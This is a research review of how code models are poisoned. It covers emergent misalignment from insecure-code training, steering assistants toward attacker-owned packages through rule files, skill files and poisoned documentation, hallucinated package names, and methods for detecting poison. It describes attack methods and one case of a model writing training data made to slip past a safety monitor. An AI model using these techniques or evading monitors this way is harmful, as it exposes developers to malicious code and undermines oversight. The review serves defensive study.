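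A model can learn a narrow version of a bad habit, but training tends towards the broad one. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that general misalignment fitted the training data better than a narrow alternative. To get the narrow version, they added a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. An attacker who only contributes data can't add this penalty to the victim's training.

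Broad misalignment is less of a problem for the attacker than it seems, because the model usually learns the insecure coding habit first. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on about 5,400 insecure examples, and trained secure versions for comparison. They saved copies during training and tested each on insecure coding and on 240 unfinished sentences about subjects such as power and violence. In the seven runs that ended in broad misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the insecure-coding skill before the difference in misalignment from the secure version became statistically significant.

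The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had seen only about 1,000 examples by the last copy without a significant side effect, but it had already learned 93 percent of the skill in one run and all of it in the other. The low-rate attacks in earlier sections mostly used between 20 and a few hundred poisoned samples, which may be well below the number at which the side effect appears. The comparison is rough because those models were smaller and often saw each sample several times.

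Most models never reached that point consistently. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one. Larger models were more susceptible (r = 0.67), although the correlation depends mainly on those above 200 billion parameters. Many of the poisoning experiments described earlier used models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the absence of hostile answers from those models would mean very little.

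Truthfulness, measured on a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, fell in 13 runs, while broad misalignment appeared in seven. In two of the 13, the drop began before the model had learned 6 percent of the coding skill. In the other 11, the model had learned 99 percent of the skill on average before truthfulness fell, so a truthfulness test would usually detect the problem late as well.

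### Mixing insecure code with clean data

Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of insecure code, with secure code making up the rest. Mild misalignment appeared when 75 percent of the answers were insecure. When they used subtly wrong health advice instead of insecure code, 25 percent was enough. Activation of the toxic-speech feature inside the model rose substantially at 5 percent insecure code, or 300 examples, while the behavioural tests still found no misaligned answers. Using this signal requires access to the model's internals and a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning.

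The kind of clean data matters too. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary, helpful chat answers. They then asked the models the standard eight questions, both unchanged and with an instruction to put the answer in a Python code template. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain questions | GPT-4o, code template | GPT-4.1, plain questions | GPT-4.1, code template |
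|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when nine in ten examples were insecure, the models' answers to the plain questions showed almost no effect. The chat examples probably taught the models how to behave in a chat but not when a prompt looked like code. Wang and colleagues used clean examples that were also code, so these competed directly with the insecure ones. Commercial assistants usually learn from plenty of chat data, so the results in the table are more relevant to them.

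Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues more closely resembles a task habit. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish or seafood and contained something poisonous. The rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. A model with a bad habit in TLS code might similarly become hostile only in conversations about network security, but nobody in these studies tested that.

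Clean data can also strengthen misalignment, much as it strengthened the German-answer backdoor of Clarke and colleagues. The same team trained Qwen3-8B on answers that cheated on small tasks, all under a distinctive instruction. The model then gave misaligned answers to 6.7 percent of questions under that instruction. When four-fifths of the examples in a training set of the same size were clean, that rate was 15.7 percent, while the rate under an ordinary instruction stayed low. This effect also needs a trigger, and the team did not test insecure code, so it is only indirect evidence about triggerless coding habits.

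Further fine-tuning on clean data can remove a poisoned model's misaligned behavior outside coding without fully removing its habit of writing insecure code. Wang and colleagues gave the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code a short second round of fine-tuning. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its misaligned answers, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A developer who checked only for misaligned answers could therefore conclude too early that the model was safe.

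### The type of flaw

None of these studies compared one security weakness with another, so it is unknown whether training on missing certificate checks has the same side effect as training on obvious back doors. The effects may well differ, because a model trained on many examples of honest programmers switching off certificate checks may not associate this with malice.

The closest evidence comes from bad advice, where Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. They did not make this comparison for code. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. This may help explain why insecure code has a weaker effect than bad medical advice in most studies. It also suggests that poisoned code is relatively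 hard to detect by looking for the misalignment it causes.

### Hostile answers as a warning sign

This warning sign is useful because the tester doesn't have to guess which weakness the attacker planted. A few questions unrelated to coding, such as ones about husbands or world domination, could in principle expose a problem in any part of the code. They could also expose a problem in training data that looked fine beforehand. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would pass a safety monitor but make a small research model misaligned, and after enough attempts it succeeded. The search targeted broad misalignment and allowed practice against the monitor, so it does not show how often poisoned code would pass.

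The number of answers a tester needs depends heavily on the questions. A tester would need about 50 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer if the misalignment rate were 5.9 percent. The tester would need about 750 at 0.4 percent, the upper limit for GPT-4o on plain questions in the mixed-data experiment, but only 12 with the code template and 20 percent insecure data. Testers looking for this sign would therefore do better to put unrelated questions into a coding format, preferably that of the data they are worried about.

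Small differences in the rate are hard to interpret. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that most evaluations use from fewer than ten to about fifty questions, so the result is sensitive to the choice of questions. Models fine-tuned in the same way can also differ because of random variation in training, according to *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a post by the researchers who discovered the effect. A positive result would not identify poisoned code as the cause, since fine-tuning on bad medical advice or risky financial advice has the same side effect.

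Hostile answers to unrelated questions have not been tested as a warning sign at realistic poison rates. The lowest share of insecure code in these mixtures was 5 percent, whereas the attacks on instruction data succeeded with 1 percent and some of those on code completion with 0.2 percent. Extrapolating downwards is risky because the rate of hostile answers does not fall in proportion to the share of insecure code. For GPT-4o with the code template, cutting that share from 90 to 20 percent barely changed the overall rate, and on some individual questions the rate went up. Testing lower shares would take fairly few resources. Researchers could take a large model with a habit planted at a poison rate of 1 percent or less, confirm that it writes the insecure code, and then ask it unrelated questions in a coding format. Until someone does this, a lack of hostile answers is no evidence that a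 code assistant is free of planted habits.

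## Steering which packages the assistant imports

A dependency is more useful to an attacker than an insecure line such as `verify=False`, because the package's owner can keep changing what it does. The package may be harmless, even useful, when a developer installs it, and the owner can add malicious code in a later version. That code then runs with whatever access the program has, for example to passwords or customer records.

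The attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* has a similar advantage. Its poisoned agents download a script from a fixed web address and run it, so the attacker can rewrite the script at any time without changing the model. A package gives the attacker slightly less control, because a new version reaches a project only when someone updates the package or sets up the project on another machine, and many projects fix the exact version they use.

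The delay also makes the poison harder to recognise. A poisoned sample with an insecure pattern contains the flaw itself, but one that uses the attacker's package contains only an import line and a few ordinary calls. The package may not contain malicious code yet, or may not even exist. Ye, Su and Qian (2025) point out in *ImportSnare*, their work on poisoned documentation, that an attacker could plant a package name, see whether models suggest it, and only then upload the package.

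### From an import line to running code

If an assistant writes a program that imports the attacker's package, and the package isn't installed on the developer's machine, Python stops with a missing-module error. The developer then runs an install command, which downloads whatever package the registry lists under that name. Some of the package's code may run during installation, and some will run when the program imports it.

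Ye and colleagues note that the error message leads people to the last step, since the obvious fix is to install the missing package. They assume the developer doesn't know the package's official name and runs suggested code without checking what it installs. Official names are easy to get wrong, partly because a package's name in the registry can differ from its name in the import line. For example, developers install the machine-learning library scikit-learn under that name but import it as `sklearn`.

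The attack can still fail if the developer notices the strange name, the registry has removed the package, or the program crashes because the package lacks a function the assistant tried to use. An agent that installs packages by itself removes the first obstacle.

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such an attack succeeds from start to finish. A rule file tells a coding agent how to work on a project, and developers often download one that a stranger wrote. The researchers added text to these files to steer agents from a well-known package to a copycat. They built ten copycats that worked like the originals but also printed a harmless message, and hosted them on a local imitation of PyPI.

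The table shows averages over five packages, calculated from the published results. All the models ran in OpenHands, an open agent framework.

| Model | Agent imported the copycat | Program ran and used the copycat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58% | 28% |
| Devstral-Small-2-24B | 68% | 63% |
| GLM4.7-Flash-30B | 84% | 75% |
| Gemma4-31B | 92% | 87% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 94% | 86% |

The second column leaves out tasks on which the agent's program fails even without an attack, so the two columns cover slightly different tasks. The smallest model had the largest drop from import to execution, probably because it was worse at installing the copycat or getting a program to work with it. The stronger agents almost always executed the copycat after importing it, so greater capability makes an agent more likely to complete this kind of attack.

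The test conditions favored the attacker. The team turned off the agents' requests for human approval and, in these tests, tuned the added text on the same framework and model they then attacked. A copycat that behaves exactly like NumPy or pandas would also take real effort to build, although an attacker could copy most of it from the original's public code.

### Training data and attacker-owned packages

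In a limited search, I found no published experiment in which poisoned training data, without a trigger, made a code language model prefer an attacker's package. The claim that this would work is based on experiments with other payloads and on attacks that don't change the model. I think the claim is probably right, but nobody seems to have measured how much poisoned data the attack would need.

The closest experiment attacked an older kind of tool, LibRec (2013), which recommends libraries to developers by comparing their projects with existing ones. LibRec represents each project as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every library the project uses, and suggests libraries from the projects with the most similar rows. Nguyen, Ruscio and colleagues published the first version of the attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), and Di Sipio gives the details in *Conceptualization and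 Development of ML-based Recommender Systems for Software Engineering*.

The attacker adds fake projects to the data. Each one lists the library the attacker wants to promote, plus three to ten popular libraries that make the project resemble many real ones. The developer's project contains nothing unusual, so the attack has no trigger.

The dataset had 1,200 projects and 13,497 libraries. No real project used the planted library, so LibRec would never have suggested it without the attack. With a poison rate of 5 percent, LibRec put it among its top ten suggestions for 15 to 64 percent of test projects, depending on how many popular libraries each fake project listed and how many similar projects LibRec used. With 15 suggestions instead of ten, the highest share of test projects was 67 percent. Raising the poison rate to 10 percent did not clearly make the attack more effective, but several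 of the published figures for the two poison rates are identical to the last digit, which may be a copying error.

In *Adversarial Attacks to API Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Di Sipio and colleagues tested three tools that suggest function calls. They planted data in real open-source projects and got the tools to recommend fake or harmful calls.

These experiments show that an unknown library can get from public code into developers' suggestions, but a language model is a harder target. LibRec recommends ten libraries at a time, so the planted library can appear alongside the real one, whereas a code assistant usually writes one import for each job, so the planted library would have to replace the real one. LibRec is also designed to copy from its nearest neighbours, while a language model averages over all its training data. The 5 percent poison rate in these experiments is also far higher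 than the rates in most attacks on code models.

Work on language models covers other parts of the attack. Cotroneo and colleagues planted vulnerable code without a trigger, and Sun and colleagues did the same with chosen words in poems, but neither team planted packages. The attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* comes closest to delivering a package, because it makes agents fetch and run outside code, but it needs a trigger, such as a folder path containing a certain company's name.

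That study's success rate of about 92 percent is also weaker than it sounds, because a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. If every prompt were equally susceptible, each attempt would work about 8 percent of the time.

A more worrying finding for packages is that its poisoned documents worked better in most settings when they stated the planted rule in ordinary prose, such as a change log or manual page, than when they imitated conversations with an agent. An attacker promoting a package would naturally write documentation and tutorials for it, and these may teach a model to use the package even if they contain little code.

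The training formula gives a rough estimate of how many poisoned files an attacker would need. If an attacker added 250 files that fetch web pages with a new package to the public collection with 4,019 `requests.get` files, the package would appear in 6 percent of the examples, compared with 16 percent for switched-off certificate checks. To appear in most of the examples, the package would need more than 4,000 added files, compared with nearly 3,200 for switched-off checks. These estimates ignore other honest packages that fetch web pages, so the real gap is probably wider.

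As with insecure settings, a rarer task, such as connecting to an obscure device, would take far less poison but reach fewer developers.

Once the model has chosen it, a package does have one advantage for the attacker over an insecure setting, because the import line comes near the top of a file and everything below has to fit with it. An assistant that has imported the attacker's package will call it throughout the program, much as the models in the 2021 autocompletion study tended to repeat the first choice in a file.

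This would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could invent a package, import it in a known share of the fine-tuning examples for one task, and count how often the model imports it on clean prompts. They could host the package locally, as Wang and colleagues did, to avoid putting anyone outside the laboratory at risk. A model fine-tuned without those examples would almost never import the package, so even a small effect would be easy to detect.

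### Favourite libraries

Models already have strong package preferences that no attacker planted. Ye and colleagues gave two models the beginning of a Python file, which contained a comment about importing a machine-learning package followed by the word `import`, and asked each for 100 completions. DeepSeek-V3 wrote `sklearn` every time. GPT-4o wrote `sklearn` 89 times and `scikit-learn` nine times. Both names refer to the same library, but Python doesn't accept a hyphen in an import.

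The 100 completions are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The team used a temperature of 0, which makes a model pick its most likely answer, so most of the replies were the same. Completions at higher temperatures varied only slightly more, which is better evidence, but they still came from a single prompt. An earlier version of the test by other researchers found a mixture of TensorFlow and PyTorch, so the favourite can change from one generation of models to the next.

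The 2025 study of library preferences mentioned in the first section also found that models favour widely used libraries. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) found the same bias for online services. The models it tested mostly favoured Google and Amazon, and sometimes replaced the provider in a user's existing code with a favoured one.

These preferences make it harder for an attacker to get a new package recommended, but a package that did become the default would reach nearly everyone who asked for that task. The replaced providers also suggest that a strong enough preference can override what the developer has already written.

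### Packages that do not exist

Models also recommend packages that nobody has published, a mistake known as package hallucination. An attacker can look for these invented names, register one and wait for a developer or agent to install it. This requires no access to the training data.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models. At least 5.2 percent of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models, and the invented packages had 205,474 different names. The researchers then reran prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name appeared in all ten runs in 43 percent of cases and in none of them in 39 percent.

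How often the assistant repeats an invented package name matters more to an attacker than how many names it invents. Registering a name that appears only once is useless, but a name that appears on every run will eventually reach a developer who asks the same question.

More recently, in *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on Python requests. The models used an ordinary skill file, a set of reusable instructions much like a rule file. The table shows how often their answers contained an invented package, with the range across four sets of requests.

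| Model | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 13–32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9–15% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0–4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0–2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0–4% |

The code-specialised models did much better than the two general ones. For three of the five, the worst results came from requests based on packages that had become popular in the past year, which the models had probably seen less often. The test sets were small, and the largest model's 4 percent is consistent with one bad answer out of 27. The rates are also per answer instead of per package, so they don't directly show whether models have improved since Spracklen and colleagues' work. None of the five is a leading model by late-2026 standards.

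Models sometimes hallucinate imports of packages that don't exist, so an unfamiliar name wouldn't by itself stop a model from importing an attacker's package. An attacker who relies on hallucination has to use the names the model invents, whereas poisoning would let them choose the name and the task that leads the model to import it.

The two attacks could also reinforce each other. Once an attacker has registered an invented package name, they can publish a manual, example programs and a public repository for it. A later model could then train on real examples that use a name that began as a mistake.

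### Scam addresses in clean models' code

The evidence closest to real-world poisoning concerns web addresses. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) describes an audit that started from known scam websites, many of them likely to attract developers. The researchers identified what each site supposedly offered and had a model write harmless programming requests on the same subject. They gave these requests to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, and in 4.24 percent of cases the resulting code contained a malicious address.

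The researchers then collected 1,559 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious code and tried them on seven models released in 2025. Between 12.7 and 43.8 percent of the answers were malicious. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the team chose requests that had already produced malicious code. But they show that the problem is not limited to one company or one training set.

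The most likely explanation is accidental poisoning. Scammers publish convincing documentation to attract human victims, data collectors gather it, and the models learn the addresses. If so, attackers can get names they own through a commercial model's whole training process by publishing web pages, and laboratory experiments skip that process. In some cases, though, a model asked for a certain kind of service may have made up a plausible address that a scammer had also chosen for its plausibility. Finding the address in the training data would settle the matter, but outsiders rarely have access to that data.

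*Hallucinating AI Hijacking Attack* (2024) collected examples of language models suggesting libraries already known to be malicious, including npm packages that steal information about the user's system and a Python package that sends out local files. These demonstrations don't measure how often this happens. A model may also have learned such a name from a security report and repeated it without the warning.

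### Poisoned documents and instruction files

Several attacks steer package choices without changing the model. The attacker puts a package recommendation into something the assistant reads while it works, and doesn't alter the user's request.

Many assistants search a collection of documents for each request and add the most relevant ones to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Ye and colleagues poisoned real documentation, altering it so that it ranked highly in the search and recommended a copycat package. They then tested six well-known models on requests they had not used to prepare the attack. The table shows how often the copycat appeared in an import, averaged over the target names in each language and calculated from the published figures.

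| Model | Python (12 names) | Rust (5 names) | JavaScript (4 names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8% | 17% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 41% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 32% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14% | 24% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% | 68% | 12% |

Import rates vary widely between package names, which the averages don't show. Five of the 12 Python names imitate the same plotting library, seaborn, and one of those five contains the word "malware". GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 each imported that package in 53 percent of answers. The published percentages for seaborn fit a test of only 15 requests, which would make this eight answers per model, still a surprising number for a package with that name.

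Ye and colleagues suggest, based on the low success rate of one malicious JavaScript package, that models have learned to avoid packages known to be malicious. Their figures don't support this well. For most models, that package succeeded at least as often as the other JavaScript names. A real malicious Rust package had the highest success rate of all 21 names for five of the six models, reaching 96 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

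Even when the team only added a comment recommending the copycat package for security, without improving the document's ranking or refining the wording, GPT-4o mini imported the package in 13 percent of answers on average. The rate for the full attack on the same Python names was 33 percent.

In another test, the attack on the plotting library matplotlib began to work on DeepSeek-V3 once more than 3 percent of the documents about matplotlib, or 0.01 percent of the whole database, were poisoned. The same rate can't be assumed to work in training, which has no search step to pick out documents on the subject and rank the attacker's above most of the honest ones. In the main matplotlib test, poisoned documents made up 0.15 percent of the database but about seven of the ten documents that the model saw for each request.

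Liu and colleagues put the recommendation in a skill file, which persists across requests. Their main target was a made-up package with a name similar to Requests. The table compares a skill file that openly recommends the package with one that an automated search improved. It shows how often the package appeared in an import, an install command or a list of dependencies, again as a range across the four sets of requests.

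| Model | Open recommendation | After automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2–13% | 39–79% |
| Phi-4-mini | 5–19% | 21–36% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15–67% | 32–90% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 10–63% | 52–94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 17–88% | 62–100% |

These rates are upper limits. The automated search optimized only for getting the package into the answers. It had no penalty for naming the package openly in the file, so a careful reader might have spotted it. The high rates also come mostly from requests written by a language model. On real questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, the largest model's rate was 62 to 64 percent instead of 97 to 100. The team counted suggestions and did not install anything.

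When the skill file openly recommended a misspelling of Requests, the 14-billion-parameter model never used it, apparently because it corrected the spelling, but it used a package name made of meaningless letters in 45 percent of answers. Ye and colleagues also found that misspelled names tended to do worse. This suggests that a model's knowledge of the real package may offer some protection against near-identical names, including in training-time attacks. However, the automated search raised the misspelling's rate to 74 percent. Defenders who look only for misspellings could also miss the names that work better.

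Wang and colleagues found the same gap between simple and refined instructions in rule files. With a standard hand-written attack, agents imported the copycat package in 15 percent of tasks on average, compared with 79 percent for the researchers' refined attack. The detectors they tried either missed most of the altered files or raised too many false alarms.

All three studies support the later half of the case for package poisoning, that models readily import a package they have never seen when something recommends it, and that agents will install and run it. Whether training data could serve as that recommendation is a separate question. An instruction in the prompt is present on every request, whereas a habit has to be learned from scattered examples, compete with legitimate code for the same task, and survive any later training.

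For most attackers, a malicious rules or skill file is also easier to use than poisoned training data. The file takes effect as soon as somebody downloads it, and the attacker can test it beforehand on a copy of the agent. Poisoned training data may take months to reach a finished model, or may never reach one. But if it does, it could affect every user of that model, including those who never download anyone else's rules or skills.

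A developer who sees a strange import can narrow down the cause by running the assistant without its rule files, skill files and retrieved documents. If the import disappears, one of those probably caused it. If it stays, the source may be in the model, but to tell a planted name from an invented one, the developer still needs to find out who registered the package and when.

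## Telling poisoned samples from ordinary bad code

A developer can look up a suspicious package's owner and registration date, but an insecure line such as `verify=False` has no such record. Clean models also write such lines regularly because they are common in public code. Anyone searching for poison in training data or a model's answers therefore has to distinguish it from ordinary insecure code.

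### How often clean models write insecure code

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot coding tasks chosen for their security risks. About 40 percent of its answers contained a vulnerability, as Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) recount in *Security of LLM-generated Code*. Measurements from 2026 range from under 2 percent to 74 percent, largely because the tasks differ.

In *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026), ten open models did ordinary coding tasks, and between 1.7 and 5.1 percent of the answers had a weakness of at least medium severity. Rates are much higher in tests that focus on security-sensitive tasks. In Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), models failed 44 percent of such tasks on average, almost the same as a year earlier, and the best model, GPT-5.5, failed 32 percent. Veracode sells tools for finding and fixing these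 flaws, so it has an interest in reporting a high number, but *Broken by Default* (2026) reports an even higher average of 56 percent for seven somewhat older models.

The highest figure comes from cryptography. In *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for production-ready code without mentioning security, and 74 percent of the answers had at least one weakness. GPT-4o scored the answers strictly, counting a missing necessary step, such as a check that nobody has altered the encrypted data, as a weakness. Its scoring was right in about 86 percent of the cases that experts checked.

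How often a clean model writes insecure code also depends on the code around the request. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) cut a piece out of real C and C++ projects and had coding agents fill the gap. They prepared two versions of each project, one in which similar code elsewhere handled memory safely and one in which it did not. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91 percent of the time in the first version and 42 percent in the second. Across five models, the average gap was 35 percentage points. An insecure answer may therefore be caused by insecure code in the user's own project rather than by poisoned training data.

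Honest mistakes can also spread through training data and affect code assistants much as triggerless poisoning would. Around 2010, a short JavaScript program for serving files from a website began to circulate. It joins the path in the visitor's request to the name of a public folder but never checks that the result is still inside that folder, so a visitor can request private files elsewhere on the server. Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, found 1,756 public projects in which they could exploit this flaw. Popular chatbots reproduced it even when asked for secure code. The researchers suspect that many developers thought the program was safe because web browsers tidy up such paths before sending them, so a quick test in a browser doesn't reveal the flaw.

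### Why one sample does not reveal intent

The hash function MD5 is unsafe for signatures and passwords but harmless for many other uses. Semgrep's rule *insecure-hash-algorithm-md5* flags every call to Python's standard MD5 function unless the code states that the hash is not used for security. In the filtering experiment by Improta and colleagues, one function the rule flagged used MD5 to hash a vehicle's listing number. Nothing in the request suggested that the number needed to be secret.

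Code often uses weak hashes for purposes unrelated to security. In *To Fix or Not to Fix*, Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) scanned professionally maintained Java projects for misused cryptography and reviewed 157 of the alerts by hand. About a quarter of those involving Java's main hashing class concerned code with no security purpose. They call these alerts "effective false positives" because the scanner applied its rule correctly but developers have no reason to act. For *Java Cryptography Uses in the Wild* (2020), researchers reported weak hashes to project maintainers, some of whom replied that they used them for archiving files or for building the web address of a user's profile picture. One project needed SHA-1, a weak hash, because a database plugin did not support the stronger alternative.

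Old code is another source of innocent flaws. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, examined The Stack v2, a large public collection for training code models. Even its cleaned and deduplicated version contained files affected by 6,947 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. In many cases, someone had fixed the original project, but copies of the old file remained elsewhere. Test code that deliberately disables certificate checks is also a source of innocent flaws.

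If an attacker imitates these honest examples well, even a perfect reader of code cannot tell the poisoned files from the honest ones. For example, an attacker might add 250 similar files to the public collection in which 427 already skip the certificate check. A reader who sees only the files' contents would then have to give each of the 677 a 37 percent chance of being poisoned. A better estimate needs information from outside the file, such as who uploaded it and whether many similar files appeared at the same time.

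### Looking for samples that stand apart

Some detection methods look for samples that affect the model in an unusual way, without considering what the code means. Improta tested two of them, along with static analysis, on triggerless poison of the kind Cotroneo and colleagues had used. The training set had 1,200 descriptions, each paired with a piece of Python code. Improta poisoned 5 to 20 percent of the pairs, then fine-tuned three small models on the set: CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, which also uses the code's grammatical structure.

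In the spectral signature method, the defender trains a model on the suspect data, runs every sample through it, and records the model's internal representation of each one as a long list of numbers. The defender then subtracts the average list from each list and finds the direction in which the lists vary most. Each sample's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction, and the defender flags the samples with the highest scores.

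The mathematics shows when this can work. Let ε be the poison rate, C the spread of the clean samples' representations, P the spread of the poisoned ones (both as covariance matrices), and d the difference between the two groups' averages. The spread of the whole dataset is

(1 − ε)C + εP + ε(1 − ε)ddᵀ.

A trigger gives the poisoned samples a shared feature that the clean ones lack, which makes d large. The last term can then dominate, and the direction of greatest variation points from the clean samples to the poisoned ones. Without a trigger, d may be close to zero. The direction then reflects ordinary differences between programs, such as subject or length, and the samples with the highest scores are unusual ones, whether or not they are poisoned.

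In this experiment, Improta took the representations from the encoder, the part of the model that processes the request. In CodeBERT and CodeT5+, the encoder receives only the description, which the attacker had left unchanged. A trained model would therefore produce the same representation for a poisoned pair as for its safe counterpart. The method could still detect that the poisoned tasks were about similar subjects, but not that their code was insecure.

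The table shows the share of flagged samples that were poisoned. Flagging samples at random would give a share equal to the poison rate.

| Poison rate | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | AST-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 7% |
| 10% | 5% | 21% | 8% |
| 15% | 7% | 42% | 9% |
| 20% | 3% | 50% | 25% |

CodeT5+ was the only model with which the method consistently did clearly better than chance, and even then it missed at least 72 percent of the poisoned samples. With CodeBERT, it never did better than chance.

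Improta summarises each result with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged samples that are poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned samples that the method flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best F1 for spectral signatures was 0.34, for CodeT5+ at 20 percent poison. Flagging all 1,200 samples would have scored 0.33, though spectral signatures flagged only about a tenth of the data.

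Activation clustering also starts with a trained model. The defender records the activations of the model's last hidden layer for each sample and compresses them to a few numbers. A clustering algorithm then divides the samples into two groups, and the defender treats one group as poisoned. The method relies on the model reaching its answer differently for poisoned samples, for instance by reacting to a trigger instead of to the task.

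Without a trigger, the model may not process poisoned samples differently from clean ones, but the clustering algorithm still splits the data into two groups. Improta tried four combinations of compression and clustering. On clean data, one combination flagged 61 percent of the samples for CodeT5+, while another flagged 1 percent. With poison present, the best F1 was 0.40, for AST-T5, and these best scores came at a poison rate far above that of most attacks. A defender would also not know in advance which combination to choose.

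These models are small and, unlike current assistants, don't usually process the request and the code together. A current assistant's internal representations would therefore contain some trace of the insecure code, which might make detection easier. But GPT-2 also processes the two together, and both methods did badly on it in the 2021 experiments by Schuster and colleagues.

### What static analysis catches

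Static analysis needs no trained model, because it looks for insecure code directly. Improta scanned the same training sets with Semgrep:

| Poison rate | Poisoned samples | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – | – | 91 |
| 5% | 60 | 35 | 25 | 80 |
| 10% | 120 | 73 | 47 | 62 |
| 20% | 240 | 149 | 91 | 38 |

Semgrep did better than the other two methods, with an F1 of 0.40 at 5 percent poison and 0.70 at 20 percent. It caught about 60 percent of the poisoned samples at every poison rate, as expected from a tool that checks each sample separately. As the rate rose, a larger share of the samples it flagged were poisoned, mainly because there was more poison to find.

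False alarms also fell, from 91 to 38, as poisoned samples replaced 240 safe ones. This suggests that about 22 percent of the replaced samples had been causing false alarms, compared with 4 percent of the clean samples that remained. Safe code for a security-sensitive task often resembles the unsafe version, so a scanner is most likely to make mistakes on this kind of code.

Real attacks often use much less poison. Let p be the poison rate, r the share of poisoned samples that the scanner catches, and f the share of clean samples that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct is then

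rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

At 1 percent poison, the training set would contain 12 poisoned samples. If Semgrep caught 58 percent of them, as it did at 5 percent poison, it would find 7. If it flagged clean samples at the same rate as in the unpoisoned set, it would also raise about 90 false alarms, so only about 7 percent of its alarms would be correct. At 0.1 percent poison, less than 1 percent of its alarms would be correct.

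Counting Semgrep's alarms would not reveal the attack either. It would flag about 97 samples in the poisoned set and 91 in a clean one, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

A language model can examine code more flexibly than a fixed rule, but it can also raise more false alarms. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), leading general-purpose models of early 2026 wrongly flagged between 15 and 46 percent of safe functions. At 15 percent, a model that caught all 12 poisoned samples in the example would also raise 178 false alarms. A specialised security model flagged 9.7 percent of safe functions, and newer general models may well do better than those tested. Benchmark scores can also overstate how well a detector works. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites a detector whose F1 fell from 68 to about 3 percent after researchers removed duplicated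 and mislabelled examples from the test.

### Removing insecure code whoever wrote it

A curator who only wants a safer model can delete insecure code without identifying the attacker, because code that disables a certificate check teaches the same habit whether a criminal or a student wrote it. If the curator deletes a harmless function by mistake, the dataset loses one training example, but nobody is wrongly accused. In Improta's dataset with 5 percent poison, deleting everything that Semgrep flagged would have removed 35 of the 60 poisoned samples and 7 percent of the clean ones, which most developers could accept losing.

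In an experiment by Improta and colleagues, this kind of filtering more than halved the share of flawed functions in the model's output, which is good evidence that it improves the code a model writes. The filter discarded about 257,000 flagged or broken functions, or 6 percent of the data. Only about 44,000 of these had a security flaw, so a developer concerned only with security could have kept most of the rest.

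Two of the researchers also checked 400 of the alarms by hand and judged 97.75 percent to be correct. This is consistent with the many false alarms in Improta's study of poison detection, because that study used code that people had already reviewed and labelled as safe. A scanner can be very good at finding bad code in public data and still be poor at identifying which of it an attacker planted.

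A newer experiment, *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025), used the scanner Bandit to remove 6,965 of 113,811 Python functions, then compared a model trained on the rest with one trained on everything, using five prompts. On three prompts, neither model wrote code coherent enough to judge for security, and on a fourth, both wrote safe code. The model trained on filtered data wrote safer code only on the fifth, which asked for a database lookup, and one prompt is far too few to show a general effect.

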